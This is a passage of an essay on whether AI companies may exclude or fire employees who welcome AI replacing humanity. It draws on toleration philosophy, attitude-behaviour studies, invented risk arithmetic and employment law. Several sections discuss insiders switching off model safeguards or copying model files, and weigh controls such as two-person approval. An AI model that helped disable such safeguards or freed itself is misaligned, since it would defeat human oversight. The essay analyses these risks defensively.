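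Mill adds that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he cannot be mistaken. He considers the objection that governments act on opinions that might be mistaken whenever they levy taxes or go to war. He replies that people may act on an opinion as long as others remain free to prove it wrong, but may not assume its truth in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

By this standard, a company that keeps a successionist off a release team is only acting on its opinion, since he can still publish essays against it. Firing someone for his posts, as Michael Druggan says happened to him, comes much closer to silencing people, because anyone who wants to keep such a job has to stop posting.

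Mill trusted discussion because people can correct their mistakes, but extinction is a mistake they couldn't correct. That gives his followers a strong reason to stop anyone from causing it, but no reason to stop people from discussing it, because discussion is how a society could discover the mistake in time.

### Who would do the judging

Whoever may penalize beliefs has to decide which beliefs are dangerous, and that power is easy to abuse. Locke observed that a ruler is afraid of other churches but never of his own. Good intentions offer little protection against such abuse. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the best and most enlightened man of his time. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he sincerely thought their religion would break up society.

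The people best placed to judge successionists have interests of their own, as Dario Amodei's business rivals did in the dispute over handoverism. The category of successionist can also widen. Dan Hendrycks's proposal covers utilitarians, so an official enforcing it would have had to monitor John Stuart Mill, who defended freedom of opinion in *On Liberty*.

This objection is much weaker against a single employer than against a state. An employer has to choose who fills a dangerous job, and will judge the candidates' characters anyway. A candidate whom one manager misjudges loses one job, but if a federal rule defines successionism badly, everyone who falls under the definition loses access to every job the rule covers.

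### The exceptions that defenders of toleration made

In the same letter, Locke excluded atheists from toleration, arguing that promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist". Society depends on people keeping their word when nobody is watching, and he thought only the fear of God could make them do so. This is an early fitness argument. Like the modern one, it is based on the person's lack of a motive, and it applied even to someone who denied God only in thought.

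His other exceptions come closer to covering successionism. He wrote that rulers should not tolerate opinions "contrary to human society", but he expected few examples because he thought no sect would be mad enough to teach something that endangered its own members. He also distrusted groups that claimed a special right to rule, or to break faith with outsiders, and that asked for toleration only until they were strong enough to seize power. Hendrycks has roughly the same fear about utilitarians inside AI companies.

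Locke protected "speculative" opinions, which concern only what is true, more firmly than "practical" ones, which influence how people behave. The prediction that AI will replace humanity is speculative. Sutton's advice not to resist succession is practical, and a world without humans is about as contrary to human society as anything could be. But Sutton claims no special right to rule and has not said that promises to humans don't count. Locke's rules would deny toleration to a successionist who thought himself entitled to deceive everyone else for the sake of future machines, but it is unclear whether they would deny it to the others in this controversy.

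Few people would now defend what Locke said about atheists, and Pierre Bayle had answered the argument before Locke published it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* recounts that Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, lost his job over religion in 1681, when Louis XIV dissolved the Protestant academy where he taught. Bayle and his colleague Pierre Jurieu fled to Rotterdam. Soon afterwards Bayle published a book about a comet in which he proposed that an atheist could be virtuous and that a whole society of atheists was possible. Jurieu later used the book to accuse him of atheism.

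Bayle's main reason was that people seldom live by their principles. The drinkers and womanizers whom everyone suspected of atheism were too busy to care whether Descartes had proved God's existence, and the real atheists he knew were thin, studious men. He thought love of praise, fear of disgrace, temperament and the law keep people in order whatever they believe about heaven. If the same is true of successionists, which is an empirical question, their philosophy is a poor guide to what they would do with a dangerous model. But declarations of loyalty to humanity would then be a poor guide too. And even if few successionists act on their principles, that is not very reassuring if one who does could cause irreversible harm.

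Mill objected to Locke's exception for a different reason. English courts in his day refused to hear evidence from anyone who did not profess belief in God and an afterlife, and in 1857 a court denied a foreigner justice against a thief on this ground. Mill pointed out that the rule, which supposedly kept liars out of court, admitted atheists who were willing to lie about their beliefs and excluded only the honest ones. A question about successionism on a job application would likewise screen out only the successionists who answered honestly.

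Mill also allowed an exception, but it depends on the circumstances in which someone expresses an opinion. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By this test, Page could tell a party guest that digital life should replace humans, and Druggan could post his philosophy on X. But an employee who urged a colleague to switch off a model's safeguards that night could be penalized, like the man outside the corn dealer's house.

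### The absolute protection of thought

International human rights law also distinguishes holding a belief from expressing or practicing it. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Under the treaty, states may not interfere with a person's inner thoughts and conscience, which lawyers call the forum internum, even in a public emergency. But they can restrict the expression or practice of a belief by law where this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights.

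Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, proposed that the absolute part covers four elements: nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts or alter their thoughts by illegitimate means, and states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, a role held by an independent expert.

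The ban on punishment covers beliefs, desires, fantasies and even intentions that a person has not carried out, whether or not the punisher has guessed them correctly. It would protect a successionist who daydreamed about setting an AI free but did nothing about it, and an employee whom software had wrongly identified as a successionist from his messages. Shaheed mentions a similar worry, that employers who monitor brain activity might punish workers for thoughts about joining a union.

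This protection may not help successionists much. Other people usually learn of a belief because the believer has expressed it, as Druggan did, and expression falls under the weaker rule. The ban on forced disclosure would matter more if an employer questioned people who had never expressed their beliefs. But a job candidate is free to leave and apply elsewhere, so it is unclear whether an interviewer's question compels an answer.

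The law on freedom of thought is also undeveloped. Shaheed calls his report the first attempt within the UN system to describe the right comprehensively, and he found that the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, had hardly ever ruled on it. One scholar who advised him called it the only human right "without any real application". The principle clearly forbids jailing people for their thoughts, but it doesn't settle whether an employer must trust someone after learning what they think.

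### The case that belief is not a private matter

Some philosophers think people can be blamed for what they believe as well as for what they do. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts and lets the ship sail. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths even though his belief was sincere, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He argues that no belief is purely private, because beliefs guide what people do and spread to others.

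Clifford argues that someone who holds a belief without having inquired fairly is unfit to investigate the question, because he can no longer look at the evidence as an open-minded person would. An employer could say this of a successionist who takes it for granted that AIs will be happy.

But Clifford faulted the shipowner for how he acquired his belief, "not what it was". A successionist who had studied the evidence on machine consciousness for years, and kept listening to critics, would pass Clifford's test. An executive who loves humanity but has talked himself into thinking that his next model is safe would fail it, because he is doing what the shipowner did. Clifford gives employers a reason to examine how people handle doubt, which is probably more useful than asking what they think of human extinction.

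Clifford's second story is about careless accusers. On an imaginary island, agitators accuse the followers of a minority religion of stealing children, and try hard to damage their careers. An official inquiry finds the accused innocent. Clifford condemns the agitators for not having made a fair inquiry, and he would have condemned them even if the accused had been guilty. Anyone campaigning to remove successionists from AI companies should also make a fair inquiry first, and a remembered conversation or a shared house is not enough evidence.

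Philosophers have more recently debated whether a belief can wrong somebody even if no action follows. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) argues that it can ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). In one of its examples, a recovering alcoholic seems entitled to an apology from his partner for mistakenly believing that he has started drinking again. An unjust society can produce evidence that appears to support racist beliefs, and *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (Basu, 2018) argues that someone who follows that evidence may still wrong the people the beliefs are about. Basu concedes in *Can Beliefs Wrong?* that the idea of a belief wronging someone "can sound ridiculous".

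Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why the idea that a belief can wrong someone is puzzling. Whether a belief would hurt someone has no bearing on whether it is true, so the hurt looks like the wrong kind of reason to give the belief up. And if the evidence already counts against the belief, the moral complaint seems to add nothing. Marušić and White still think that beliefs can wrong people. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, a reply to Basu and Schroeder, denies this. On its view, if a man's partner wrongly believes he has been drinking and leaves him because of it, the leaving may wrong him, and so may some of the partner's attitudes, but the belief does not.

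Successionism fits this debate awkwardly. The usual examples involve thinking badly of a particular person or of a group that others already look down on, while the successionist ranks everybody, including himself, below a future machine. A mother might well resent a colleague who thinks that her children could be replaced by something better. But even if he wrongs people by thinking this, the natural remedy is an apology, and nobody suggests that the suspicious partner should lose her job. Basu's view would also protect successionists to some extent, because a manager who concludes from a few posts that an employee would help to kill everyone is believing the worst of him on slight evidence.

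### Is refusing someone a powerful role a punishment?

Nobody has a right to the job of deciding when a powerful AI is safe to release. Defenders of disqualification can therefore argue that a company takes nothing a successionist is entitled to when it gives that job to someone else. He is worse off for losing the chance, as he would be if he lost it to a better candidate.

Locke gives them some support. He describes punishment as the loss of goods that a person "might and ought to enjoy", which seems to leave out a job the person had no claim to. He also thought every voluntary society, including one of "merchants for commerce", needs rules for admitting and excluding members, and he let churches expel people who would not accept their teaching. But he insisted that a church could not deprive anyone it expelled of property, whereas a company that dismisses someone stops paying him. Mill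 thought that for people without independent means, being unable to earn a living was as bad as prison.

Refusing someone a job can be unfair without being a punishment, even if the defenders are right that nobody has a right to any particular job. A company that kept everyone with black hair off its release team would be treating them unfairly. Locke used almost the same example when he asked his readers to imagine a country that did not let people with black hair or grey eyes trade or "live by their callings". He predicted that they would band together and become as dangerous to the ruler as any religious sect. A successionist's opinion is a fairer reason to refuse him than his hair color only if it affects how he would do the job, and the employer has to show that it does.

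Suppose an employer can justify keeping a researcher off the release team, and leaves her pay, her title and the rest of her work alone. She has lost some influence and perhaps some pride, but it would be an exaggeration to call this punishment. Now suppose the company also bars her from safety research, from training new models, and from every meeting where colleagues discuss unreleased ones. Each step may have a sensible security reason. But if building these models is the only work she knows how to do, she can no longer practice her profession, even though she is still paid. If the few other leading companies adopt the same rules, she can't return to it by changing employers.

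The employer's purpose helps show whether it is punishing her. A company that cares only about the risk should be willing to give her the role back once it finds another safeguard, such as a colleague who independently checks her decisions. It should also worry about employees who pose a similar risk because of, say, heavy debts. If it keeps her out regardless and ignores the employees in debt, it is probably punishing her for her opinion. The same is true if she could get the role back just by announcing that she had changed her mind, since an announcement would not reduce the risk.

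The effect of a restriction matters as well as its purpose, because well-meant precautions can together leave someone as badly off as a deliberate punishment would. According to Shaheed, the Human Rights Committee has treated restrictions on access to employment or public life as a form of coercion that violates Article 18. Being barred from one role puts little pressure on a person to give up a belief, but a researcher who can't work anywhere in her field until she gives it up is under a great deal of pressure, even if every company turned her away only for safety reasons.

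## Do people act on beliefs like this one?

Bayle claimed that people seldom live by their principles, while the fitness argument assumes that some would. No study measures how successionists at AI companies behave, so nobody has tested either idea on them. Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about other things, such as the risk of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. These estimates don't show who would welcome the outcome, since someone who answered 50% may be horrified by it.

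The evidence that does exist is about other people with other beliefs, and it resembles the case of successionists only in part.

### Attitudes and behavior in general

For about a century, psychologists have studied whether people's attitudes predict their behavior, and some early results were discouraging. *Attitudes*, a handbook review (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), describes a 1934 study in which hotel and restaurant owners across the United States treated a visiting young Chinese couple much better than the owners' stated attitudes suggested they would.

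Later researchers pooled many studies and found a moderate link between attitudes and behavior. *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38, on a scale where 0 means that attitudes don't help to predict behavior and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies and found an average of .41. If half of a group favors doing something and half of the group does it, a correlation of .38 means that 69% of those in favor do it, and so do 31% of the rest.

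Sabotage at an AI company is difficult and almost everyone disapproves of it, unlike most of the behavior in these studies. Wallace and colleagues found that the correlation fell to .30 when social pressure and the difficulty of the behavior were both one standard deviation above average. In a 1993 dissertation covering 240 studies, *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, Wallace had also found that attitudes are better at predicting whether people approach or avoid something than whether they help or harm. Both findings suggest that successionism would predict sabotage less well than, say, liking a candidate predicts voting for them.

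Kraus, however, found stronger links between attitudes and behavior when people were certain of an attitude, had held it steadily and had direct experience of what it concerned. Someone like Richard Sutton, who has defended his views in public and worked on AI for decades, seems to meet all these conditions.

Attitudes toward a specific behavior also predict that behavior better than general attitudes do. Tormala and Rucker point out that loving Yosemite National Park may not predict visiting it very well, because people who love it may hate the drive and the crowds. Their attitude toward visiting is a better guide. In *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, Glasman and Albarracín (2006) pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants and found an average correlation of .51 between attitudes and behavior. The correlation was .58 when experimenters had asked about a specific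 behavior, such as voting for a policy, and .44 when they had asked only about the policy.

The belief that AI should replace humanity is a general attitude, like loving Yosemite. An employer would have much better reason to worry about an employee who expressed a specific one, such as "I would switch off a safeguard if I thought the model deserved to be free."

Glasman and Albarracín also found that attitudes and behavior correlated at .54 when people expressed their attitude and acted on it in similar settings, both public or both private, but at only .37 when the settings differed. Posting an opinion on X is public and secretly copying a model's files is not, so the lower correlation is the more relevant one here. But attitudes predicted behavior better when the issue touched people's values (.54 against .43), as successionism does.

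The pattern in these numbers is more useful than the exact figures, because the numbers come mostly from college students in laboratories, who formed their attitudes during the experiment. About half of the conditions involved trivial things like puzzles and videos, and the longest gap between attitude and behavior was about two weeks.

People who hold the view more strongly may not be proportionally more likely to act on it. *The Attitude–Behavior Relationship Revisited* (Bechler et al., 2021) used data from 4,101 online participants and 321,876 online reviews, and found that behavior changes most when an attitude crosses from negative to positive, and less as it becomes more positive. If successionists followed this pattern, the mild ones would be nearly as risky as the fervent ones. But Tormala and Rucker suggest that for a high-stakes decision like buying a car, people may do nothing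 until their attitude is extremely favorable. Sabotage seems more like buying a car than leaving a review, so someone who thinks replacement "would be OK" is probably much less likely to attempt sabotage than someone who longs for replacement.

Most of this research is correlational, so it can't establish that the attitude causes the behavior. An employer choosing between candidates doesn't need to know whether it does, because a belief can be a useful warning sign without causing the behavior, but the question matters to anyone who hopes to reduce the risk employees pose by talking them out of successionism.

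### What ethicists believe and what they eat

Ethics professors are a closer comparison than students with puzzles, because they have thought hard about abstract moral questions and some of their conclusions call for unusual conduct. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed professors in five US states about eight moral issues, including eating the meat of mammals. They sent out 980 questionnaires and received 573 responses: 198 from ethicists, 208 from other philosophers and 167 from professors in other departments.

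| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported never eating it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Individual professors' opinions about eating meat predicted whether they ate it at dinner, although the comparison between groups looks like strong support for Bayle. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but they had eaten it at dinner almost as often. Across all three groups, however, 27% of those who rated eating meat as bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of everyone else. None of the twelve people who gave it the worst possible rating had eaten it at that meal.

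The two results are consistent. Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat. Within those two groups, people who condemned it were roughly 25 points less likely to have eaten it the night before. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected gap in meat eating of about 10 points between the groups, and the actual gap was 8. A belief can therefore affect what individuals do even when two groups with very different beliefs behave much alike.

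However, the professors reported their own meals, and some probably made their answers look better than the truth. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check one behavior, replying to students, by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students. Professors who thought it wrong to neglect students' emails answered 63% of the test emails, and the rest answered 61%, so their moral opinion made no detectable difference. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three test messages, only 31% answered all three.

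In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview of their research, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists on average behave no differently from other professors. A repeat of their survey among 417 professors in German-speaking countries largely confirmed this, except that the ethicists disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

So even scholars who believe that a common practice is wrong often continue it, even though stopping would be legal and fairly easy. Most successionists seem even less likely to risk prison for their view. Successionism also demands less than vegetarianism, because someone who thinks it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity has no duty to do anything about it.

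### Radical opinions and radical acts

Political violence resembles sabotage more closely than eating meat does, because it is rare, criminal and dangerous to the person who attempts it. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) argue that radical opinion and radical action are largely separate. They describe one pyramid that ranks people by opinion, from those who don't care about a cause to those who feel a personal duty to use violence for it. A second pyramid ranks people by what they do, from nothing, through legal activism and then illegal acts, to attacks on civilians. A person can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other. McCauley and Moskalenko restated the model in a 2026 chapter, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*.

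A well-known estimate, that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them, rests on a rough comparison. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which is about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who had taken part in jihadist violence was perhaps in the hundreds. Nobody tracked what those 50,000 people did, and some people may tell a pollster things they don't deeply believe. Some of those who took part in the violence also had no radical ideas, since people join violent groups out of love for a friend, for revenge or for status. That would make the share of believers who act even smaller.

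McCauley and Moskalenko use the 1% figure to argue that governments should fight violence and leave ideas alone, because a government that targets ideas multiplies its enemies by a hundred. This is good advice for a police force dealing with a large population. But few companies would knowingly give someone with a 1% chance of sabotage control over a dangerous machine. If the rate among people without radical ideas is far below 1%, as it presumably is, then holding such ideas is a strong warning sign, even though nearly everyone who holds them is harmless.

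McCauley and Moskalenko also suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few radicals act. Humam al-Balawi posted violent jihadist material online for months and did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. Most people who daydream about machines replacing humanity have no way to bring it about. An engineer with access to an advanced model has more opportunity, so the low rate of action among radicals may understate the risk he poses.

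One attack shows that somebody may act on a belief that human life should end. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the building. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his anti-natalism, the view that people should not be born, and his pro-mortalism, roughly the view that death is better than life. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) quotes a recording in which he allegedly called himself "anti-life".

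Prosecutors charged a second man, Park, with supplying chemicals for the bomb. According to OPB, court papers describe him as a frequent poster in an anti-natalist forum for nearly a decade, and relatives told investigators he had made pro-mortalist statements since high school. If the charges are true, he held the belief for years before he acted on it violently. A manager who read his posts in 2020 and concluded that he would never act on them would have seen nothing to contradict that for about five years.

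Unlike Bartkus, successionists look forward to something that comes after humans, and bombing a clinic does nothing to bring it about. His case shows that someone can act on abstract philosophy about whether humans should exist. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people share his views and live peacefully. He may also have had other motives. When OPB reported the charges, investigators had not said why he chose that clinic or whether he meant to die.

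### A worked example with invented numbers

An employer deciding whether to exclude successionists needs to know how many dangerous and how many harmless people the rule would remove. That depends on how common the belief is and how often people with and without it would misuse their access. Nobody knows these rates, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees and 750 of them, or 15%, are successionists. That percentage is the sum of Andrew Critch's two guesses and is probably too high. Suppose also that 1 in 500 successionists would misuse their access at some point, compared with 1 in 5,000 other employees. Successionists would then be ten times as likely to misuse their access, which is a generous assumption for the fitness argument.

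The company should expect 750 ÷ 500 = 1.5 offenders among the successionists and 4,250 ÷ 5,000 = 0.85 among everyone else, or 2.35 in total. Excluding every successionist would remove 1.5 of the 2.35 expected offenders, along with 748.5 people who would not have offended, or 499 for each offender.

But the company can exclude only the successionists it knows about. Suppose only 40% admit the view, and offenders admit it as often as others. The company then excludes 300 people and removes 0.6 expected offenders. Offenders would probably be more secretive. If they admit the view half as often as others, the company still excludes about 300 people but removes only 0.3 expected offenders.

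| Policy | People excluded | Expected offenders removed | Expected offenders left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude nobody | 0 | 0 | 2.35 | 90% |
| Exclude every successionist | 750 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 57% |
| Exclude those who admit it | 300 | 0.6 | 1.75 | 83% |
| Exclude those who admit it, with offenders half as likely to do so | about 300 | 0.3 | 2.05 | 87% |

The last column assumes that employees decide independently. It also leaves out replacements. Filling all 750 vacancies with people who weren't successionists would add 0.15 expected offenders.

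The company could instead use safeguards. If requiring two people to approve any copying of model files stopped half of all attempts, it would stop about 1.2 of the 2.35 expected offenders, whatever they believed. That is twice as many as the company would stop by excluding the people who admit the view, and it wouldn't require anyone to lose a job.

The example also shows why the research on attitudes can't settle the matter. In it, successionists are ten times as likely as others to misuse their access, yet the correlation between the belief and misuse is only about .03, because hardly anyone in either group offends. A low correlation therefore would not prove that the belief is harmless. Kraus's correlation of .38 comes from much more common behavior, so it can't give the odds that a successionist will commit sabotage.

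### Vast harms, leaders and small decisions

The case for exclusion grows with the harm that one offender could do. In the example, replacing a successionist with someone else lowers the chance of misuse by 1/500 − 1/5,000, or 0.0018. If excluding him does an amount of harm *C*, to him and to the company, and misuse would do an amount of harm *H*, then exclusion does more good than harm when

0.0018 × *H* > *C*,

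which means that *H* must be more than about 556 times *C*. An employee who leaks an embarrassing memo doesn't do that much damage. One who helps to kill thousands of people does, and the 499 harmless people excluded for each offender then look like a price worth paying, however unfair it is to them.

However, excluding successionists would not be enough for a company facing harm on that scale. It would still have a 57% chance of employing at least one offender, and if a single offender could cause a catastrophe, it would need safeguards that work against everybody. Once it had them, exclusion would achieve much less. If the safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, excluding all 750 successionists would prevent 0.015 successful offenses instead of 1.5.

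Those safeguards may not stop a leader who can act alone. A chief executive might be able to overrule the safety team or order the release of a model himself. If so, his chance of misusing his power stays at 1 in 500, while the safeguards reduce an engineer's from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000. Keeping him out would also deny a job to one person rather than 750. The odds are still 499 to 1 that he would never have misused his power, so a board would be choosing between two people who are both probably safe. With so much at stake and other good candidates available, it could reasonably prefer the one with the lower risk.

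The belief may also predict a leader's conduct better than an engineer's. Wallace and colleagues found that attitudes predict behavior better when people face less pressure and difficulty, and fewer people can block a chief executive. But this is an inference from studies of ordinary people, and it would not hold for a leader tightly constrained by investors, a board and customers.

In the example, misuse is also a single forbidden act, which most employees never commit. A belief could instead influence hundreds of small, lawful decisions, such as how long to test a model, which researcher to promote or how much weight to give a worrying result. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1974 study in which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen measured people's attitudes toward being religious and asked them about 100 religious behaviors, including praying before meals and donating to religious institutions.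 The attitudes predicted each behavior poorly but the total very well.

The mathematics explains how this can happen. Suppose a belief has a correlation of only .1 with each of 100 decisions, and nothing else connects the decisions. Chance influences push some decisions one way and some the other, so they largely cancel out when someone adds the decisions up, while the belief always pushes in the same direction. The correlation between the belief and the total is then

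(100 × .1) / √(100 + 100 × 99 × .1²) ≈ .71.

In real life, traits such as ambition or a cautious temperament also connect a person's decisions, so the true figure would be lower. Nobody has shown that successionism has even a .1 correlation with any decision at an AI company. But if it does, the comparison of 1.5 offenders with 748.5 harmless people no longer describes the problem, because most successionists in important roles might tilt the company's choices slightly without breaking a rule or even noticing.

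This possibility is more worrying than sabotage in some ways, because safeguards against theft and tampering would not catch it. It is also a weaker reason to single out successionists, because an executive's wish to beat a rival to market would influence many of the same decisions, probably in the same direction and more strongly. A company worried about either influence could compare a manager's decisions over a year with those of others doing similar work, without asking anyone for their views on human extinction.

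## Does employment law protect the belief?

Nobody knows how likely successionists are to misuse their access to AI systems, but most American employers don't need to know this to dismiss one. The First Amendment's protection of speech restrains governments, not private companies. Employment is usually at will, so an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Was it something I said?*, at-will employment is the default for private, non-union jobs in every state except Montana.

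An employee fired for an opinion needs a specific law that prohibits the firing, and many places have none. The law professor Eugene Volokh mapped these laws and found that 20 states don't protect private employees' speech (Hoover Institution, *Hoover Daily Report*, 2025). After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, employers fired many workers for comments about his death, and Fortune (2025) noted that the law gave such workers little protection.

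In a hypothetical case resembling Michael Druggan's, a private AI company dismisses an engineer for posting that AI should replace humanity and that it would be fine if humans died out. She posted in her own time and from her own account, her work is good, and she has broken no security rule. No court appears to have decided a case like hers, so her lawyers would have to argue from rulings about other opinions.

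### Political activity in California

xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto, and California is one of the better places for her to sue. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to adopt any policy that controls their employees' political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 forbids them to use the threat of dismissal to push employees into or out of political activity. Both go back to a law of 1915.

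The first difficulty is whether her posts were political activity. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Gay Law Students Assn. v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1979), in which the plaintiffs alleged that a telephone company discriminated against openly gay people. The court refused to limit "political activity" to party politics. It held that people engage in political activity when they back a candidate or a cause and do something to get others to accept it. The campaign for gay rights qualified, and the court observed that the subject provoked heated political debate.

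"AI should replace us, and nobody should stand in its way" is a cause, and posting it to strangers is an attempt to persuade them. Her lawyers could add that the subject has become political. Dan Hendrycks wants the US government to block the influence of people with related views, so anyone who defends such views in public is taking part in an argument about what government should do. The company would reply that she was speculating about the far future, not asking anyone to change a law. Her case would be stronger if she had also argued against restrictions on AI research, and weaker if she had only predicted that AI will replace humanity, because predicting something isn't promoting it.

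She would then have to prove why the company dismissed her. In *Nava v. Safeway* (2013), reproduced at length by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a supermarket worker tore down a poster for Gay and Lesbian Pride Month and told managers that he objected to its message. A California appeals court held that Safeway could dismiss him for destroying its poster but not for opposing same-sex marriage. It let his case continue, partly because Safeway had only suspended a colleague who threatened to tear down the next poster.

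An AI company might likewise say that it dismissed the engineer for breaking its social media policy. *Let's talk politics* (Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks 2024), a guide for employees' lawyers, suggests that a neutral policy might survive a legal challenge if the employer applies it to all viewpoints alike. But if her colleagues had also posted freely about the future of AI, and the company dismissed only the engineer who accepted human extinction, a jury could conclude that it was punishing her opinion.

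The most recent ruling favors employers. Days after a police officer killed George Floyd, the radio host Grant Napear answered a question on Twitter about Black Lives Matter by writing that all lives matter, and his station dismissed him. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Napear v. Bonneville International Corporation* that sections 1101 and 1102 did not protect him, because he had spoken in his professional capacity. Napear was a public figure, the account carried the name of his show, and his contract included a policy that covered even his personal use of social media. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The judges also had to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule, because that court has never decided whether the statutes cover professional speech.

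The engineer's company would find this argument harder to make, because it did not hire her to have a public personality. But it could point out that she posts about AI, which it builds, that her profile may name it as her employer, and that some of her followers may read her only because of where she works. If its policy said that anything its staff wrote about AI reflected on the company, it could argue that she was never off duty. A court that accepted this on the strength of the policy alone would let employers avoid the statute by writing such a policy, which is a reason to confine *Napear* to people whose job is to speak to the public. xAI merged with X in March 2025, so an xAI engineer who posts on X is using her employer's own product, but so are millions of people who don't speak for the company.

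Suppose she had posted nothing and the company only suspected her. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 85-404* (1986) argued that the legislature can't have meant to protect open Democrats while letting employers dismiss secret ones. Such a policy would push everyone to declare a position, which is a way of controlling their politics. By this reasoning, a company could be breaking the same law if it used software to search its staff's private messages for successionists and dismissed the ones it found. The opinion does not bind courts, and it helps her only if successionism counts as political.

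The statutes may also protect job applicants, as the California Supreme Court suggested in a footnote to its 1979 decision. A company that asked candidates about human extinction and rejected some for their answers would therefore be taking a legal risk. Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks explain that since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the protected activity, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

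### Other American laws

In New York the engineer would probably lose. Section 201-d of the state's Labor Law protects political activities outside work, but it defines them as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, and raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group (New York State Senate, *Discrimination against the engagement in certain activities*). That definition doesn't cover posting about humanity's future. The text dates from September 2023, and *New York Assembly Bill A03983* (New York State Assembly), introduced in January 2025, proposed to change the definition.

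Section 201-d also protects lawful leisure activities, including hobbies, and she could argue that philosophy is her hobby. But New York's courts have read this provision narrowly, and the argument gets weaker the more seriously she takes successionism. The statute also excludes activities that materially conflict with the employer's business interests.

She would be much better protected in Connecticut. The First Amendment itself restricts only the government, but Section 31-51q of Connecticut's General Statutes lets employees sue private employers that discipline or dismiss them for exercising First Amendment rights. The speech has to be about a matter of public concern, which human extinction surely is, and must not substantially or materially interfere with her job performance or her working relationship with her employer. A company could argue that nobody can work with a safety researcher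 who wouldn't mind if the safety work failed, but it would have trouble arguing this about someone who maintains the payroll system. The law thus allows an employer to argue that the belief makes someone unfit, but only for a particular job. It doesn't cover applicants, however, and no leading AI company has its headquarters in the state.

Seattle forbids employers from discriminating based on political ideology, which its ordinance defines as ideas about the purpose, conduct, organization, function or basis of government, whether or not any party holds them. Handoverism fits this definition well because it is a view about who should govern. Successionism also fits if it means that AI should rule. Someone who only thinks it would be acceptable for humans to die out has a weaker claim, because that is hardly a view about government. The ordinance also covers conduct reasonably related to the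 ideology, as long as the conduct does not interfere with the person's work.

These differences are typical. *Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity*, Volokh's survey of the state and local statutes, sorts them by whether they cover applicants as well as employees, and whether they cover individual employment decisions as well as general policies. Two engineers at the same company who wrote the same post could have quite different rights if one worked in Seattle and the other in New York.

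Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, probably wouldn't help the engineer. It protects most private employees, unionized or not, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Upholds Employee Speech Amid Stalled NLRB* gives discussions of pay, hours, staffing and safety as the standard examples, and says they are also protected on social media. The Act would protect the engineer and her colleagues if they complained online that the race to build superintelligence was exhausting them, but it wouldn't protect her for welcoming humanity's replacement by AI.

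### Successionism as a religion

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate because of religion. It doesn't mention philosophy, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, defines religion broadly. Under its rule, 29 CFR 1605.1, religious practices include moral or ethical beliefs about right and wrong that a person sincerely holds with the strength of traditional religious views, even if that person has no god or church.

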